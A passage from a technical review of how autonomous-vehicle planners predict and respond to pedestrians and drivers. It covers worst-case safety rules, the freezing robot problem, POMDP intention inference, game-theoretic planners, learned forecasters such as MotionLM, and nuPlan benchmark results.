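People who break the rules are a harder problem. In another of Pek's recordings, a pedestrian walked along the pavement looking at a phone and then suddenly crossed the road. The system normally assumes that pedestrians won't cross in front of passing vehicles, because doing so is illegal. Pek removed that assumption for this pedestrian in advance, and the car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that a separate predictive module could decide when to remove the assumption, and warns that failing to anticipate such a crossing could cause a fatal accident.

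This closely resembles Wann's example of the distracted adult at the kerb, and the legal worst case doesn't cover it. The car must either allow for anyone on the pavement stepping out or identify the people who are likely to. It might identify them from posture and gaze, without modelling what they believe.

A child hidden behind a parked car gives no such cues. Under RSS, the car may drive as if a hidden pedestrian won't run out. Suppose a child runs out ten metres ahead, and the car responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 30 km/h it stops just in time, but from 50 km/h it hits the child at about 45 km/h. Under RSS, the car wouldn't be at fault, provided it responded properly once the child was visible.

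The assumptions in RSS can vary with the location, so engineers could make cars drive more slowly past parked cars near a school. The engineers would need to know where children are likely to be, but not what a particular child intends. A theory of mind wouldn't help much, because neither a person nor a machine can infer the intentions of a child they can't see.

### The freezing robot problem

If engineers drop these assumptions, the car may be unable to move. Suppose it allows for anyone on the pavement to step out at any instant, accelerating at 2 m/s². Someone standing a metre from the car's path could reach that path in one second. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in that second, but it needs 23 metres to stop, including half a second to respond. If the person is 18 metres ahead, the car can't stop before reaching them or get past before they step into its path.

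Below about 22 km/h, the car can always do one or the other. If the person is half a metre from the car's path, the limit falls to 9 km/h, and at a quarter of a metre it falls to zero. On a narrow street with crowded pavements, the car would stop even if everyone was standing still.

In the freezing robot problem, a robot stops because it finds no safe way through. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) points out that there usually is one, and that the robot may make unnecessary manoeuvres instead of stopping.

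RSS avoids the problem partly by assuming that pedestrians will stop for cars. On a residential street, it assumes that a standing pedestrian might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second but will then slow down at the same rate, and so move only 50 centimetres. The car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian. On roads where cars have priority, RSS can assume that people on the pavement won't suddenly run out at all. This lets the car keep moving, but RSS can't guarantee that it will avoid hitting someone who does run out.

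Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more accurate forecasts will leave a robot enough room to move only if the crowd is sparse. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of each person's path leaves no gap. People would often make room, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't take advantage of this. Trautman describes one run in a cafeteria in which a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

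In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues report 488 runs in that cafeteria, at the California Institute of Technology, where a robot had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best planner did about as well as a person driving the robot by remote control. For safety, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

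This seriously challenges the idea that cooperation matters only for progress, because the robot that ignored it was also less safe. But none of the planners in the experiment kept a fallback that allowed for every movement people could make, so the experiment doesn't show that worst-case planning is unsafe. A cafeteria also has no lanes or priority rules for who should move, so the results apply best to places like the station car park in Leeds or the streets of San Francisco after the fireworks.

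An AV can also be very cautious without freezing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) rated 112 collision-free runs in which an AV merged into a roundabout with other traffic. Based on how close the vehicles came to colliding, it rated 64 runs "ultra-conservative", 39 conservative, nine normal and none assertive. Any planner can drive this cautiously if its designers give it wide margins.

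### Is stopping safe?

A worst-case planner usually relies on being able to stop, but a stationary car can be in a dangerous place or block an ambulance. Pek's fallbacks can't end inside a junction, so the car must either stop before it or clear it. This rule would have helped in the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars stopped at junctions. On a motorway, the car may not need to stop. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that uses reachability analysis, can end a fallback by handing over to a cruise control system that provably keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

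Sometimes swerving is safer than braking. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says that when an object suddenly appears in front of a car, the car must swerve into the next lane if that would avoid a crash without causing another, even if doing so breaks a rule about lane markings.

Braking suddenly can also endanger the people behind. RSS therefore forbids a car to brake harder than the drivers behind it are entitled to expect. In the earlier example, a driver 1.7 seconds (25.7 metres) behind could cope with braking at 8 m/s². But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that drivers doing 30 metres a second on a motorway commonly stay less than 1.5 seconds (45 metres) behind the car in front. If one of them runs into an AV that has stopped, the driver is at fault under RSS, but assigning blame doesn't protect anyone from injury. A planner that takes account of traffic behind as well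 as ahead could brake earlier and more gently when someone is following closely. It would need to measure the gap, but not to infer why the driver is so close.

### Checking a planner that does predict

In many current designs, the planner uses predictions to choose a path, and a worst-case check decides whether the car may follow it. Pek's main planner worked this way, proposing paths based on the most likely movements of other road users. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each part of the software that proposes a path to also supply a fallback that avoids everywhere others could be in the worst case. *SanDRA* has a large language model suggest actions. The system uses other vehicles' most likely paths to rule out actions that would break traffic rules, and reachability analysis to rule out unsafe ones.

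Combining prediction with a safety check is the best reply to the freezing robot problem. Prediction helps the car make progress, and if a prediction is wrong, the check should still prevent a collision. The planner can include a model of how people react to the car, and the safety guarantee doesn't depend on that model being right. The car can also edge forward while it has room to stop, which gives people a chance to move aside before it has to rely on them doing so.

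In a dense crowd, however, the car may not have that room. Suppose the planner correctly predicts that people will part to let the car through. A strict check must still account for the possibility that they keep walking towards it, so it may reject the plan and leave the car where it is. The car then loses much of the benefit of predicting people's reactions.

Engineers can loosen the check by adding predictions to it. The system in *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) uses pedestrians' intentions to compute where they could go. If the software predicts that someone will wait at the kerb, it can exclude the road in front of them from the area the car must avoid, so the car can keep moving. But the guarantee then depends on that prediction being right, and the person may still step into the road.

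## How do planners represent other people's goals and reactions?

A car that relies on someone to wait at the kerb needs to estimate how likely they are to wait and weigh that against the harm if they don't. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built planners that do both. The first estimated where pedestrians were going, and later ones also estimated how drivers would react to the car.

Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to braking, for lost time and discomfort, and a penalty of 100 to failing to brake for someone who crosses. If the pedestrian at our kerb has a probability *p* of crossing, driving on has an average penalty of 100*p*, so the car should slow down unless *p* is below 1 per cent. If *p* is 30 per cent, the average penalty for driving on is 30, so the car slows.

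As the car slows, it keeps tracking the pedestrian. Suppose that, at any given observation, people who are waiting are four times as likely to be standing still as people who mean to cross. Each time the car detects the pedestrian standing still, the odds of crossing fall to a quarter of their previous value. They start at 3 to 7 and drop to 3 to 28, 3 to 112 and 3 to 448, or probabilities of about 10, 2.6 and 0.7 per cent. After the third observation, the car can speed up again.

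The car would have slowed down at first even if it couldn't estimate intentions, so here inference mainly allows it to proceed. When a car keeps going by default, inference can instead give it a reason to brake. If the software gives everyone on the pavement a 0.5 per cent chance of crossing, the car drives past them at normal speed. But if one of them leans forward, which people who mean to cross do three times as often as others do, the probability rises to 1.5 per cent and the car should brake. Inference then makes the car safer, as it would have for the pedestrian with the phone in Pek's recording.

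The calculation works only if the sightings are independent. A camera might take ten pictures a second, and someone who is standing still in one will almost certainly be standing still in the next, whatever they intend. Software that treated three successive pictures as independent would make the car speed up after 0.3 seconds, when the real probability might still be nearly 10 per cent.

Hitting someone is also far worse than 100 needless brakings. If it is as bad as a million, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above one in a million. Ten independent sightings of someone standing still would in theory be enough to bring the estimated chance below that threshold, but no model of pedestrians is likely to be that accurate, because some people stand still for a long time and then run for a bus.

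### Planning with a belief

A car can also ease off slightly and look again before deciding. Suppose that easing off carries a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the car able to stop after three more sightings. Suppose also that people who are waiting always stand still, while people who mean to cross stand still in a quarter of sightings. The car brakes if the pedestrian moves and drives on otherwise. The average penalty is 0.1 for easing off, plus 0.295 for braking and 0.469 for the rare person who stands still in all three sightings and then crosses. The total is about 0.86, which is lower than the penalty for braking at once.

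Roboticists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The state includes everything that matters to the decision, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's goal. The car can't observe the goal, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible goal. After each observation it updates the belief:

new probability of goal *g* = *η* × P(the movement just seen, if the goal is *g*) × old probability of *g*

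Here *η* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The planner then looks for the actions with the best average result, taking into account what it might learn as it acts.

Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, in *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, applied this method to a self-driving golf cart. In simulation, they compared it with a planner that made the same inferences but acted as if the most likely goal were certain. They ran each test 4,500 times and counted an accident whenever the vehicle came within a set distance of the pedestrian. At a zebra crossing, with no random errors in the vehicle's movement, the comparison planner had an accident in 4.8 per cent of runs and the POMDP planner in none. Both took about the same time. The POMDP planner's advantage shrank as movement became less predictable. On a road without a crossing, where pedestrians moved fairly erratically,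 the comparison planner had an accident in 6.1 per cent of runs and the POMDP planner in 5.9 per cent.

One run at the zebra crossing shows where the difference came from. After five seconds, the pedestrian was about equally likely to walk straight on or to cross. The likeliest-goal planner kept its speed, and a second later, when the pedestrian turned towards the road, it could no longer stop in time. The POMDP planner allowed for both possibilities and accelerated, so it got past before the pedestrian crossed. This avoided a collision, but speeding up at a zebra crossing because someone might be about to use it breaks a convention, and in many countries the law. The planner's rewards covered collisions, delay and speeding, but not who had right of way.

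Bandyopadhyay's team also simulated a junction where the other driver could be distracted, oblivious, impatient or opportunistic. The POMDP planner, which wasn't told the driver's style, did almost as well as planners that knew it in advance, while planners that assumed the wrong style usually did badly. But this was a fairly easy test, because the other driver always had one of the four styles the planner knew about.

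In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) ran a self-driving golf cart in a busy university plaza. The software assigned a probability to each of a pedestrian's possible goals, which were standing still or reaching places such as shop entrances and a bus stop. It kept every probability above zero, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero if the pedestrian changes their mind.

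In one run, a pedestrian walking across the cart's path stopped to make a phone call. Standing still soon became the most likely goal, but the cart kept slowing because that estimate could still be wrong and a mistake would be serious. It passed only once the estimated probability that the pedestrian would stay put was high. The cart never went faster than 1.5 metres a second, and an emergency brake stopped it if anyone came within half a metre.

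Bai and colleagues then ran more than 10,000 simulated trials with recorded pedestrians, comparing their POMDP planner with a simple controller that chose its speed according to the distance to the nearest person. A near miss meant passing within half a metre of someone at more than 1 metre a second. The POMDP planner had near misses in 0.43 per cent of trials and took 38.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.92 per cent and 48.4 seconds for the simple controller. So modelling goals made the cart safer and faster, but Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the simple controller was a weak baseline. A worst-case planner with a fallback would have been a stronger one. The recorded pedestrians also couldn't react to the cart.

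### The cost of looking ahead

A POMDP planner has to consider every sequence of actions and observations. Three possible actions and ten possible observations at each step give about 24 million sequences over five steps. Bai's cart could make about 10³¹ different observations at each step, and it planned 90 steps ahead.

To limit the computation, the software drew a limited number of possible futures at random and searched for a plan that did well on average across them. Sampling 100 futures reduces the 24 million sequences in the small example to at most 24,300. This let the cart choose a new action three times a second on an ordinary four-core computer. The software still tracked only the six nearest pedestrians, and sampling can miss an unlikely future in which someone gets hurt.

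Later planners in this line also modelled reactions. *PORCA* (2018) keeps each pedestrian's goal as a hidden variable and also predicts how pedestrians will move around the vehicle. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), which plans for dense, unregulated traffic, adds attention as a second hidden variable and assumes that only attentive road users try to avoid a collision. The attention variable distinguishes the two pedestrians described at the start, one watching the car brake and the other reading a message, without modelling what either believes.

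These golf-cart experiments are now old, but planners still track beliefs, as Shi's *DriveMind* did in 2026 with its competing interpretations of a scene.

### Learning what drivers want

On a motorway, everyone is going the same way, so a planner learns more from how much a driver minds losing time or getting close to another car than from a list of possible destinations. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates these preferences by inferring the goals or penalties that would make observed behaviour sensible.

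Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used it to build a planner that takes drivers' reactions into account. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as keeping to a preferred speed, staying in lane and avoiding other cars. The features are fixed in advance, and the software looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. It assumes that drivers usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes:

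probability of an action ∝ e^(reward of the action)

Suppose a driver can let a merging car in, which loses a second, or close the gap, which brings the two cars uncomfortably near each other. The driver lets the other car in eight times out of ten, four times as often as closing the gap. If each lost second is worth −1, closing the gap must be worth about −2.4, because e^−1 is about four times e^−2.4. The model can then be used to predict behaviour in situations that haven't been observed. For example, if letting the car in would lose three seconds, the driver should do so only about 35 per cent of the time.

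The planner uses these rewards to compute the driver's best response to each of its possible plans, then picks the plan with the best result for the car. It may merge into a small gap because it predicts that the driver behind will brake, whereas a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle would wait.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication. At a junction, the car backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed this as a signal, just as nobody had programmed Markkula's simulated driver to stop short. In other cases the car drove more aggressively, merging in front of people to slow them down and blocking two lanes to make someone move into a third.

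In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) let the car probe drivers as well. It might inch forward at a junction to find out whether the other driver is paying attention. The planner receives a reward for reducing its uncertainty, measured as entropy. If it assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the driver's response makes one of those states 90 per cent likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the planner receives a reward of 0.53. The abstract reports that active probing was significantly better than passive watching.

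The 2018 study's evidence from people was limited. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that eight people took part, using a simulator that showed the road from above. The analysis relied largely on inspecting average paths and recording whether people yielded.

### Driving as a game

Sadigh's planner assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and adapts to it. But a driver can't see the plan and may be trying to make the car adapt instead. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats driving as a game in which both sides keep responding to each other.

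Their planner has two layers. The upper layer plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified description of the two cars. It works backwards from the end, calculating for each possible situation how the human driver would probably respond to each of the autonomous car's actions and which action is best given those responses. It stores the value of every situation in a table. The lower layer plans the autonomous car's exact path over the next half-second and uses the table to evaluate the situation that path leads to.

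Fisac and colleagues tested the planner against a simulated driver on a two-lane motorway. With the lower layer alone, the autonomous car failed to overtake a slower car because it accelerated and then braked again. With the most detailed version of the upper layer, it first drove up close behind the slower car, which gave that car's driver a reason to move over. If the driver stayed put, the autonomous car changed lanes and overtook.

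This is tailgating, and it shows how much the car's behavior depends on the rewards engineers give it. Fisac and colleagues rewarded the car for being in the left lane and for being ahead, and they point out that designers can also include other people's comfort and safety. With those rewards, a better model of how people react would help the car avoid pressuring them.

The computation needed to solve the game grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Fisac and colleagues calculated their tables in advance and limited the method to pairs of vehicles. Their most detailed table covered about 227,000 situations for two cars. Adding a third car at the same resolution would raise that number to more than four billion.

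A game can also include uncertainty about the other player. *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, by Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, simulates a lane change in which the joining driver estimates whether the driver already in the lane is distracted or unwilling to give way. The joining driver could update these estimates from the other car's acceleration, and in some runs from explicit signals too. The simulation ran 30,000 encounters for each set of conditions and made distraction much more common than it is in real traffic. Both drivers did better with communication, even though both were selfish.

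When the drivers knew little about each other, however, communication reduced crashes by 36 per cent but increased near misses by 17 per cent. Bitar and colleagues suggest that the joining driver took more small risks while avoiding potentially catastrophic ones. Crashes were rare, so the 36 per cent figure is based on few events. But the result is plausible, because drivers who know more about each other can use smaller gaps.

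### Selfish and generous drivers

In the simplest games, drivers care only about their own rewards. Psychologists use a measure called social value orientation to describe how much weight people give to others. It takes the form of an angle, *φ*:

value of an action = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other person's reward

At 0 degrees, people care only about themselves, at 45 degrees they care equally about themselves and the other person, and at 90 degrees they care only about the other person. At negative angles, they will accept a loss to make the other person worse off.

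Suppose that letting a car merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging driver's reward by 2. The driver weights their own reward by the cosine of their angle and the other driver's by the sine. At 10 degrees, the merge is worth −0.98 + 0.35 = −0.64 to the driver, who closes the gap. At 45 degrees, it is worth −0.71 + 1.41 = 0.71, and the driver lets the other car in. The driver's choice changes at about 27 degrees. A planner that detects the driver starting to slow down can raise its estimate of the angle and start to merge.

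In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues combined game theory with social value orientation, an angle that represents how a driver weighs their own interests against other people's. In a statement published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, they said that estimating this angle reduced prediction errors by 25 per cent, a result they validated on 92 merges by human drivers. They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers who were not merging.

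Merging drivers may seem more selfish only because they have more to lose when their lane is about to end. Suppose the driver at 45 degrees is late, and so loses 3 rather than 1 by letting the car in. The value falls to −0.71, and this driver closes the gap too. A planner that observed only the refusal might classify the driver as selfish. It could still predict the next few seconds correctly, but it might also predict that the same driver will be just as uncooperative later, when there is no hurry. A 25 per cent improvement in predicting human merges is also not evidence that a car using the predictions would merge better.

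### When the model of the person is wrong

A planner that relies on people's reactions can be dangerous if it wrongly predicts that they will give way. Fisac and colleagues found this when they added the part of Sadigh's 2016 method that estimates how each change in the car's path will influence the other driver. In a difficult merge, the planner predicted that the driver would make room, so the car moved across before it had finished overtaking and hit the other car. In other situations, the addition either made no difference or made the car similarly aggressive.

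The assumption that people are rational causes a related problem. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes it in its definition of social interaction, in which people act "to maximize benefits and minimize costs". Sadigh's model allows for mistakes but makes serious ones extremely rare. If a collision is worth −100 to a driver and braking is worth about 0, the probability that the driver fails to brake is about e^−100, which is effectively zero. But a driver who hasn't noticed the car won't brake, however bad the result. The model therefore effectively rules out the mistake that matters most for safety, unless it includes a hidden variable for attention.

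In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt Sadigh's driver model with small changes and compared its predictions with recordings of real motorway traffic. The model predicted the right kind of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car in front, only 40 per cent of the time. The details of how it drove didn't match human behaviour either.

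Siebinga and colleagues also warn against judging such models by their average distance from the recorded path. A predicted path that is only slightly too far to one side can have the driver colliding with a car in the next lane. The researchers didn't measure how much these errors would affect a car that used the model. A planner that updates its plan several times a second can correct some of them, and may need only a rough prediction of the next half-second. But 40 per cent is far too low to justify merging into a gap that is too small unless the driver behind makes room.

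In 2025, Scarì and colleagues tested an adapted version of Sadigh's planner on people. Twenty participants, in pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove through a motorway merge 40 times each. In half the trials the planner drove the other car, but the participants thought they were always driving with each other. They collided with the planner's car in 3 per cent of trials and with each other in 1 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 14 collisions in total, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

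People spent longer looking at the planner's car and generally felt less safe with it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, without being told what the colours meant. One said that a car controlled by the planner "didn't know what he wanted to do". So drivers found the planner hard to understand, even though it had a model of the driver. Its awkward driving may partly result from the adaptation, because Scarì's team had to change the simulated vehicle's dynamics and set new weights for the rewards. The simulator also had no mirrors.

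Of the participants who noticed a difference, seven became more cautious around the planner's cars and five tried to get ahead of them. A model trained on people driving among other people would not predict either reaction, because both are responses to how the planner drives. Engineers would need to keep updating the model with data from their own cars in traffic.

### Planners that lose confidence

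One response to these problems is to make the planner less sure of its model. Fisac and colleagues do this with a number, *β*, that multiplies the reward in the formula for a driver's actions:

probability of an action ∝ e^(*β* × reward of the action)

The planner predicts that the driver will almost always choose the best action when *β* is high, and assigns every action the same probability when *β* is zero.

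Suppose yielding is worth 3 more to a driver than not yielding. The planner then puts the chance of yielding at 95 per cent when *β* is 1 and 71 per cent when *β* is 0.3. If the car gains 3 by cutting in when the driver yields and loses 20 when the driver doesn't, it should cut in only if the chance of yielding is above 87 per cent. It would therefore cut in when *β* is 1 and stay behind when *β* is 0.3. Fisac and colleagues saw a similar change in their overtaking simulation, where the car overtook with *β* at 1 but stayed behind with *β* below 0.3.

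They chose these values by hand. A planner can also treat *β* as another hidden variable and update it while driving, so that its predictions become less confident after they fail. Suppose it initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to *β* being 1 for a particular driver, and 10 per cent to it being 0.1, at which yielding is only 57 per cent likely. Together these make yielding about 91 per cent likely, so the car starts to cut in. If the driver doesn't yield, the two values become about equally likely, because a refusal is about nine times as probable at the lower one. The estimated chance that the driver will yield next time falls to 76 per cent, and the car stays behind.

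Lower confidence in its predictions makes the planner more cautious, even if it can't tell whether the driver is distracted, angry or unable to see the car. It also makes the planner assign a higher probability to serious mistakes. Lowering *β* from 1 to 0.1 raises the estimated chance that a driver fails to avoid a collision worth −100 from e^−100 to e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

But a planner with little confidence in its predictions has to leave room for almost anything other drivers might do, and in dense traffic that brings back the freezing robot problem. The planner also becomes cautious only after a prediction fails. This is fine if the failure is small and early, such as when a driver doesn't slow down after the car starts to indicate. But if a driver behaves as expected until the last moment, the first failure may come too late to prevent a crash, so the planner still needs a worst-case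 check.

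## Do planners learned from data need an explicit model of intention?

Sadigh's and Fisac's planners rely on engineers to describe what drivers want, and they can cause crashes when the description is wrong. Engineers can instead train a network on recordings of traffic and let it learn whatever helps predict how people move. They then don't have to list anyone's goals, and the network may contain no quantity that represents a goal.

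### How a learned forecaster works

Waymo's forecaster *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) borrows its method from language models. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and MotionLM learns to predict the next small movement of each road user. It makes a forecast in four steps:

1. An encoder network takes in the lanes, the traffic lights and the last second of everyone's movement, and turns them into lists of numbers that summarise the scene.
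2. A second network, the decoder, gives each road user a probability for each of 169 possible movements over the next half-second (13 steps lengthways combined with 13 sideways). It then draws one movement at random according to those probabilities.
3. Everyone's movement becomes an input to everyone's next one. After 16 rounds, each road user has a path eight seconds long.
4. The software repeats this hundreds of times, groups similar results and keeps six. Each of the six contains a path for both of the road users in question and has its own probability.

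Forecasting road users jointly matters when they are in each other's way. Suppose a turning car and a pedestrian each go first half the time. Separate forecasts imply a 25 per cent chance that both go and a 25 per cent chance that both wait. But one of them nearly always gives way, so a joint forecast assigns about 50 per cent to each order. When Seff and colleagues prevented their model's decoder from using the other road user's actions, the predicted paths collided 38 per cent more often.

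MotionLM has no variable for intention, but it can still predict how one road user will react to another. The researchers fix one road user's path and let the decoder sample only the other's. In one scene, the most likely forecast was that a pedestrian would cross. When the researchers fixed a turning car's path, the most likely forecast was that the pedestrian would wait.

Seff and colleagues don't claim that MotionLM learns cause and effect. Drivers in the recordings may have braked because they saw a pedestrian look up, a cue missing from MotionLM's input. The model would then learn that people often cross in front of braking cars, and might overestimate how many will cross because a car brakes.

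### What Waymo has published since

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks of this type on recordings from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks forecast eight road users at once for 11 seconds. Their errors fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power, following roughly the same kind of curve as language models. But for a given amount of computing, the best network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a great deal of it to learn the less common cases.

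Some networks trained only on other road users, without the Waymo car's own path, could still predict that path reasonably well. Ten miles of recordings of other road users were as useful for training as two to three miles of recordings that included the car. These networks learned what a driver would do by predicting others, which is the reverse of the simulation account of theory of mind, where people predict others by asking what they would do themselves.

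The research networks received only each road user's position, speed, heading and size. Waymo's current model, called the Foundation Model, also passes on learned summaries of camera, lidar and radar data, so a pedestrian's posture could in principle affect the forecast. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini also interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes are clear, and the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

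A pure end-to-end network maps sensor data directly to steering or a path, with no separate forecast. *VLM-VPI* puts Tesla's Full Self-Driving in this group. The network may still forecast implicitly, as the probing experiments described earlier suggest, but engineers have no explicit forecast to compare with what people did.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that this makes failures hard to understand, and that a car needs an independent check on every path its software proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because newer rivals hope to catch up by using end-to-end systems. The argument is also about how to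 check a car's decisions, and doesn't show that a separate forecast improves them. Waymo itself trains its model end to end, using errors in the output to adjust every earlier stage, but its model also produces objects and forecasts that engineers and other software can read.

### A competition won with constant-velocity forecasts

In 2023, 25 teams entered a competition based on nuPlan, a simulator that recreates traffic from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry, which drove as if everyone else would keep their current speed and direction.

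Each nuPlan test lasts 15 seconds, and the planner knows exactly where everyone is. The open-loop score compares the planner's intended path with what the human driver did. The closed-loop scores reward progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping clear of others, and usually fall to zero for a test in which the car causes a collision. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive version, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000:

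acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*\*/*s*)²)

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle in front and *s*\* the target gap. Suppose *a* is 1 m/s², *δ* is 4 and the vehicle is at 80 per cent of its target speed. It accelerates at 0.34 m/s² if the gap is twice the target gap, and slows at 0.41 m/s² if the gap equals the target gap. The formula has no term for what the driver in front intends.

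The winning team's planner, PDM-Closed, extends this formula. It follows the centre of its lane and generates 15 options by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each option for four seconds against the constant-velocity forecasts, scores the results and picks the best. If the best option would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

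PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 in the team's reactive tests and 93 in the non-reactive ones. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73, which was worse than IDM alone. The competition entry also included a learned network, because the open-loop score counted towards the result. But the network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator did not use to move the car.

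When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecasts, the reactive score fell from 92 to 86 out of 100. So even very crude forecasts added six points, and better ones could have added at most eight more.

PDM-Closed's result is good evidence that a planner can do well on nuPlan without elaborate prediction, but the comparison with learned planners is less informative than it looks. Those planners were mostly trained to reproduce the human driver's path, while PDM-Closed compared several options using a scoring rule close to the benchmark's own. The team didn't test PDM-Closed with a learned forecast in place of its constant-velocity one, a test that would have isolated the value of better prediction.

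The simulated traffic was also too simple. Dauner and colleagues say that the reactive vehicles were unrealistically passive, while the replayed ones were too aggressive because they didn't react to the planner's car. PDM-Closed got a nearly perfect score even though it can't change lanes.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) examines 51 tests in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulator had failed, for example by starting the car off the road. In eight, other vehicles did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. In another 13, PDM-Closed made basic errors such as getting stuck at a stop line. Only ten involved collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles, and none required the car to negotiate a lane change.

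### More interactive tests

The same team then built interPlan, a set of 80 harder tests with jaywalkers, roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles and lane changes in traffic of varying density. In the tests, some drivers brake as soon as the autonomous car starts to enter their lane, while others react only once it is fully in. None of the planners had trained on these tests.

| Planner | How it treats other road users | nuPlan, reactive | interPlan |
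|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Forecasts constant velocity | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead | 77 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learns to predict how they respond to its plans | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | Ignores them | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | Learns to predict them with a game-theoretic model | 75 | 11 |

PDM-Closed's score fell by more than half, but it still beat every other existing planner. A new combination that used a language model to choose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner to carry it out scored even higher.

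Many of the failures had little to do with predicting people. PDM-Closed scored zero at crash sites, even though a constant-velocity forecast is correct for a wrecked car, which doesn't move. The planner stopped behind the wreck because it couldn't change lanes, and it needed to recognise that the lane would stay blocked. In the lane-change tests, it scored 62 without reaching the target lane because it earned partial credit for driving safely and comfortably.

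The jaywalking tests come closest to our pedestrian at the kerb. In them, pedestrians started crossing as the car approached, at places such as bus stops where a good driver might expect it. IDM scored 66, PDM-Closed and GameFormer 48, and DTPP 44. These results don't support models of interaction, but they are poor evidence against them because there were only ten tests, and PDM-Open scored 56 despite ignoring pedestrians completely.

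### Why a better forecast can make a worse driver

PDM-Open is a small network that receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent movement, but it had the best open-loop score in Dauner's comparison, 86, against 42 for PDM-Closed. PDM-Open's closed-loop scores were 54 and 50. A planner can therefore predict very well what a human driver will do without any information about other road users.

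One reason is that small errors build up. In an open-loop test, each new prediction starts from the human driver's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, a car that drifts ten centimetres to the left has to plan from there. The planner's training data may not include a driver in that position, so its next error may be larger. Dauner and colleagues show PDM-Open gradually leaving the road in this way.

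Open-loop scores also penalise sensible choices that differ from the human driver's. In the same example, IDM got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver, though it drove safely along it. Making IDM accelerate much more gently raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but cut its reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54.

A similar problem affects forecasts of other people. Seff and colleagues made a version of MotionLM that was given one road user's whole future path when predicting another's. Its main accuracy score rose by 8.2 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for the version given only the path up to the moment being predicted. But the extra accuracy came largely from forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. Suppose an AV is waiting behind another car. In the recordings, whenever the car behind moves forward, the car in front has usually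 moved too. The higher-scoring version is therefore more dangerous to plan with, because when it is given the AV's plan to move forward, it may predict that the car in front will get out of the way, causing the AV to drive into the back of it.

In Waymo's scaling study, forecasting and driving improved together. Baniodeh and colleagues turned their forecasters into planners with a little extra training to follow a route. They tested these planners in 30-second simulations, where some road users replayed recorded movements and learned models that could react controlled the others. A test counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Networks trained with more computing power failed less often.

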